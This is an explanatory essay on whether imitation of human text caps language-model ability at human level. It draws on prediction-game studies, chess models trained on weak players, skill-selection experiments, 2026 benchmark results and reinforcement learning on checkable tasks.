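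Text therefore contains traces of much more than its writers' thoughts, and a feature can help predict it even if no writer had that feature. So the features a model learns from human text need not be limited to those humans have.

Some readers disputed Yudkowsky's inference from these examples that predicting text is harder than being human. One objected that being human also rewards ability beyond the human level, since a more intelligent person does better at most of what people try to do. But critics of the reasoning still accepted that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level.

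Training can reward an ability that a model never acquires. No model is likely to learn to factor very large numbers from such a list, so that part of its loss would remain. As another reader pointed out, the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss that a particular system will reach. The examples remove one reason to expect a ceiling at human level, but they don't show that models will exceed it.

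There is direct evidence that language models outperform humans at the prediction task itself. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people play a guessing game with random passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Players guessed the next token, saw the correct one, then guessed the token after it. Across 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same collection, and GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, did better than every player. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which takes roughly five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

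Tokens are an awkward unit for people, which explains some of the gap. The gap narrowed considerably when the team counted only whole-word tokens, about 62% of all tokens. They could not tell whether word fragments had confused the players or whether the filter had removed many of the rare names that models predict better than people do.

A language model also has to give a probability for every possible token, which no person can do for a vocabulary of 50,000. In a second experiment, the team therefore asked people to compare two tokens at a time. This is enough in principle, because probabilities add up to 1. If h(x) is the probability that a person gives to token x, the probability of the correct token y is

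h(y) = 1 / Σₓ [h(x)/h(y)]

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The team estimated it from a sample. In each round, players saw the true next token beside one that GPT-2 small had generated, and chose one of 11 probabilities between 1% and 99%. From 1,640 comparisons by 54 people, Shlegeris and colleagues estimated that people predict text worse than GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. This evidence is weaker than the guessing game. Some players found the scoring hard to understand, and the estimate punishes anyone who is bad at putting numbers on uncertainty, even if they understand the text well.

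*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) raises the possibility that models beat people at next-token prediction because they store more general knowledge, and notes that they could still be poor at planning. Shlegeris and colleagues similarly argue that a predictor has to devote capacity to any feature that helps it guess the next token, even one that doesn't affect whether a text seems coherent. For example, knowing how often each surname follows "Professor" helps a predictor, but a person writing about a professor needs only one name. Small models can therefore surpass people at prediction partly by learning things that people have no reason to learn, most of which would be of little use for proving a theorem.

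### How a model can outperform its sources

The proof that an imitator can't beat its best source assumes that the model draws answers in proportion to their probabilities. Developers can change this with a setting called temperature. The model does this at a temperature of 1, but close to 0 it almost always picks the most probable answer.

Suppose many chess players face the same position. Each finds the best move 30% of the time and otherwise makes one of ten mistakes, each with a probability of 7%. A model that reproduces these frequencies also plays the best move 30% of the time, but if it always picks the most probable move, it plays the best move every time. Sampling at a low temperature works like a vote, which the best move wins because the players' mistakes are split among ten moves. If the players made the same mistake 40% of the time, the model would always make that mistake.

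Zhang and colleagues tested this with transformers of 50 million parameters, trained on records of online chess games. The models learned to predict the next character of each record and never saw a board or the rules. Three models learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. The team estimated each model's rating from 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of strength. With the temperature close to 0, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached about 1500, well above any player whose games they had seen. The 1500 model did not surpass the players it learned from.

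Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. In games by the weakest model, low temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning from 37.8% to just under 40% on average, but in some positions it added more than 5 percentage points. This makes sense if weak players choose reasonable moves most of the time and lose because of occasional blunders.

The team thinks the strongest of the three models failed because its sources were too alike. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, the moves became less varied as the rating limit rose. A 1000-rated player may play like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 2000-rated player knows things that a 1500-rated player doesn't, so the difference between those two isn't just random mistakes. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on only three models.

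A rating of 1500 is also far below a master's. Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts cannot. Averaging raises a model from the level of weak players only to the level of their shared understanding.

Models can also benefit from differences in what people know. The proof assumes that every author is equally likely to write about every topic, which is false. If a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions in their own field correctly and 10% in the other's, each gets 50% on an even mix of questions. If nine out of ten texts about each field come from the right expert, a model that samples faithfully gets 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, without lowering the temperature.

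In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this "skill selection" and the chess effect "skill denoising". They tested both by training GPT-2 on statements about fictional people and places, written by simulated experts with partly false beliefs. When each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, a model trained on 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. When each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts but wrote mostly about familiar subjects, a model trained on enough experts answered nearly every question correctly. For two experts, the team proved that skill selection works only if, on average, the expert more likely to write about a question is also better at answering it. This condition fails for subjects on which uninformed people write more than experts do.

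The chess result and the artificial experts show that a model that imitates many individuals can outperform the best of them. Such a model can combine the knowledge of people who have never met. What people collectively know could still be a ceiling.

### Expert reasoning that the text leaves out

Someone who expects a ceiling can reply that a model will not even reach the level of the best people, because the training data contain so little of what makes those people good. Most text is not written by leading experts. When they do write, they usually give the conclusion and leave out the failed attempts and the reasons for abandoning them, so a mathematician's months of work on a proof can end up as ten published pages.

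Yudkowsky observes that models have to predict carefully prepared text in a fixed number of steps per token, which can support either side of the argument. This means the objective rewards extraordinary reasoning, but the text gives very little help in learning it because the writers' reasoning steps are missing.

Learning such rare reasoning would also reduce the loss very little. Suppose that one token in a million depends on a deduction at the level of a leading researcher, and that a model capable of the deduction would have a loss of 1 on those tokens instead of 5. Its average loss would fall by 0.000004. By the original Chinchilla formula, adding 10 million parameters to a model of Chinchilla's size, an increase of about 0.014%, would reduce the loss by as much. Almost anything that slightly improves the prediction of ordinary text would reduce it by more, although training does not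 choose between such improvements directly. Pretraining could therefore steadily reduce the loss for a very long time before it produced the rarest kinds of reasoning.

Combining what different experts know is also much harder for models than collecting it. Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that no single expert could answer, such as where a film's director was born when one expert knew who the director was and another knew the birthplace. A Llama model with a billion parameters reproduced nearly all of the separate facts but answered only 34% of the combined questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Its accuracy was 37% when the training data stated the facts in more varied ways, and more than 60% when the model could write down the intermediate step.

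In preliminary experiments, larger models were only slightly better at combining facts without writing out the steps. Abreu and colleagues also cite Press and colleagues, who found that larger models were no less likely to get a question that combined several facts wrong when they knew each one. These results come from models that are now old or very small, but they are still a reason to think that combining knowledge depends more on how a model works through a question than on how many features it has.

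Silver and Sutton also expect human data to run short. In 2025 they wrote that the knowledge available from human data in mathematics, coding and science was close to a limit, and that developers had used up, or would soon use up, most of the sources that could still improve a strong model. They wrote that progress from learning on human data alone was "demonstrably slowing", but gave no measurements. Both are leading researchers in reinforcement learning, the method they recommend instead.

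The shortage of expert text is less serious for knowledge than for reasoning. Few people write about the law of salvage at sea, but most who do know something about it, so a model can learn from them. The same holds for whatever else experts wrote down. A model that learned only by imitation might therefore know more than any person but reason less well than the best human reasoners.

### Why human level is not a point on the loss curve

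Several people have nevertheless tried to estimate human performance on the scale used for language models. A 2020 presentation gave a perplexity of about 12 for humans and 20.5 for GPT-3, which would put GPT-3 well short of human level. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss, and a value of 12 means that a reader is as uncertain about the next word as if choosing among 12 equally likely words.

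Shlegeris and colleagues traced the figure for human performance to a study in which people rated how human sentences from weak language models sounded, but did not predict words. The study's researchers fitted a curve to the ratings and extended it far beyond the data to the score of real human writing. The human and model figures also came from different collections of text. People did worse than models much smaller than GPT-3 when Shlegeris and colleagues tested them on predicting words.

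Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, while "human level" refers to performance on particular tasks. GPT-3 was nearly twice as accurate as people at predicting the next token, yet it and other language models of the time scored well below many people on a collection of competition mathematics problems. As loss falls, models pass human performance on different tasks at different points, and on some tasks they may never pass it.

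The answer also depends on which people we compare the models with. The chess models became better than every player they learned from but remained much worse than a grandmaster. A ceiling "near human level" could mean the ability of an average adult, of the best specialist in each field, or of a team with computers and a month to work. These levels could be very far apart on the scaling curve.

This ambiguity affects Olah's suggestion that networks use increasingly alien concepts as they pass human level. Shlegeris and colleagues note that even small language models already outperform humans at next-token prediction, the task they are trained on.

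### How the systems of 2026 compare with people

The change has been largest in mathematics. Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%. Epoch later corrected many errors in the benchmark and reduced the tier to 43 problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new version in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated. The corrections make the two scores hard to compare exactly, but they can hardly explain a difference of more than 90 points.

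Solving these problems takes a breadth of expertise that few individual mathematicians could have. But a model that solves them has not necessarily gone beyond human knowledge, because people set the problems and knew the answers. New theorems are a better test. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI cautions that results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Where there is a Lean proof, the computer confirms only that the theorem follows from its assumptions, and mathematicians still have to judge how new and important it is.

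ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. When it came out in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% in early September with the foundation's standard set-up, which is the one to use for comparisons because it is the same for every developer's models. It also reports a score of 99.9% from the same period with a set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

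Both scores are for the same model, so the 37-point difference cannot come from features it had in one test and lacked in the other. Better management of Astra's context was enough to close nearly the whole gap, but someone who saw only the first result could conclude that the model lacks something people have. The standard result still shows that the model needed help with something people manage without special software.

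Models have also overtaken experts at persuasion, a much less formal skill than mathematics or coding. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, a preprint from June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This could be because the systems can recall relevant facts on any subject and reply at once, which would give them an advantage even if all their arguments came from people.

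Results in open-ended research are weaker. *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering by themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome. Two papers are too few for a general estimate, and newer models have come out since, but the failure is informative because the agents could do the technical work. OpenAI's own measurements suggest a similar limit. More than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully still needed human intervention, according to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026).

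A discovery can also be hard to distinguish from a combination of what people already knew. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026).

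### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Some of these achievements don't test the imitation argument, because the systems learned from more than human examples. When a program checks the answers in reinforcement learning, the reward doesn't depend on whether any person would have tried the same approach.

AlphaProof, a system that writes formal proofs, is the clearest case because its training is known in some detail. Silver and Sutton report that it started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, so the result was not beyond the best human mathematicians. But people wrote only about one in a thousand of the proofs it learned from, so a ceiling based on imitating people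 would not apply to it.

Benchmark scores for the latest general models do not separate the effects of pretraining from those of reinforcement learning. The best indirect evidence comes from the study of capability boundaries by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, where training after pretraining improved mathematics much more than broad knowledge. The recent gains in mathematics and coding therefore probably come largely from reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, while the breadth of models' knowledge comes mostly from human text. The division is less clear for ARC-AGI-3 because, although a program can check whether a player has solved an environment, the choice of set-up also made a large difference.

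Pretraining still affects what reinforcement learning can achieve, because a model has to succeed occasionally before there is anything to reward. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries. If its success rate is one in a billion, that chance falls to about one in a million. A model that imitates people poorly may therefore never get a first success on the hardest problems, although it can work up to them by training on easier ones.

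The source of the reward matters just as much. Silver and Sutton argue that if human experts judge an answer without seeing its consequences, a model can't discover strategies that the experts underrate. They recommend rewards that measure real outcomes, such as the strength of a new material or a student's exam results. Donations to a charity would be a reward of this kind, so a model could get better at persuasion in the same way, even though no program can check an argument. Research is harder because the value of a result may not be clear for years, and in the meantime someone has to judge it. Human judgement would then limit what a model can learn, but this limit would be higher than the one set by imitation, because people can recognise many good ideas they could not have had themselves.
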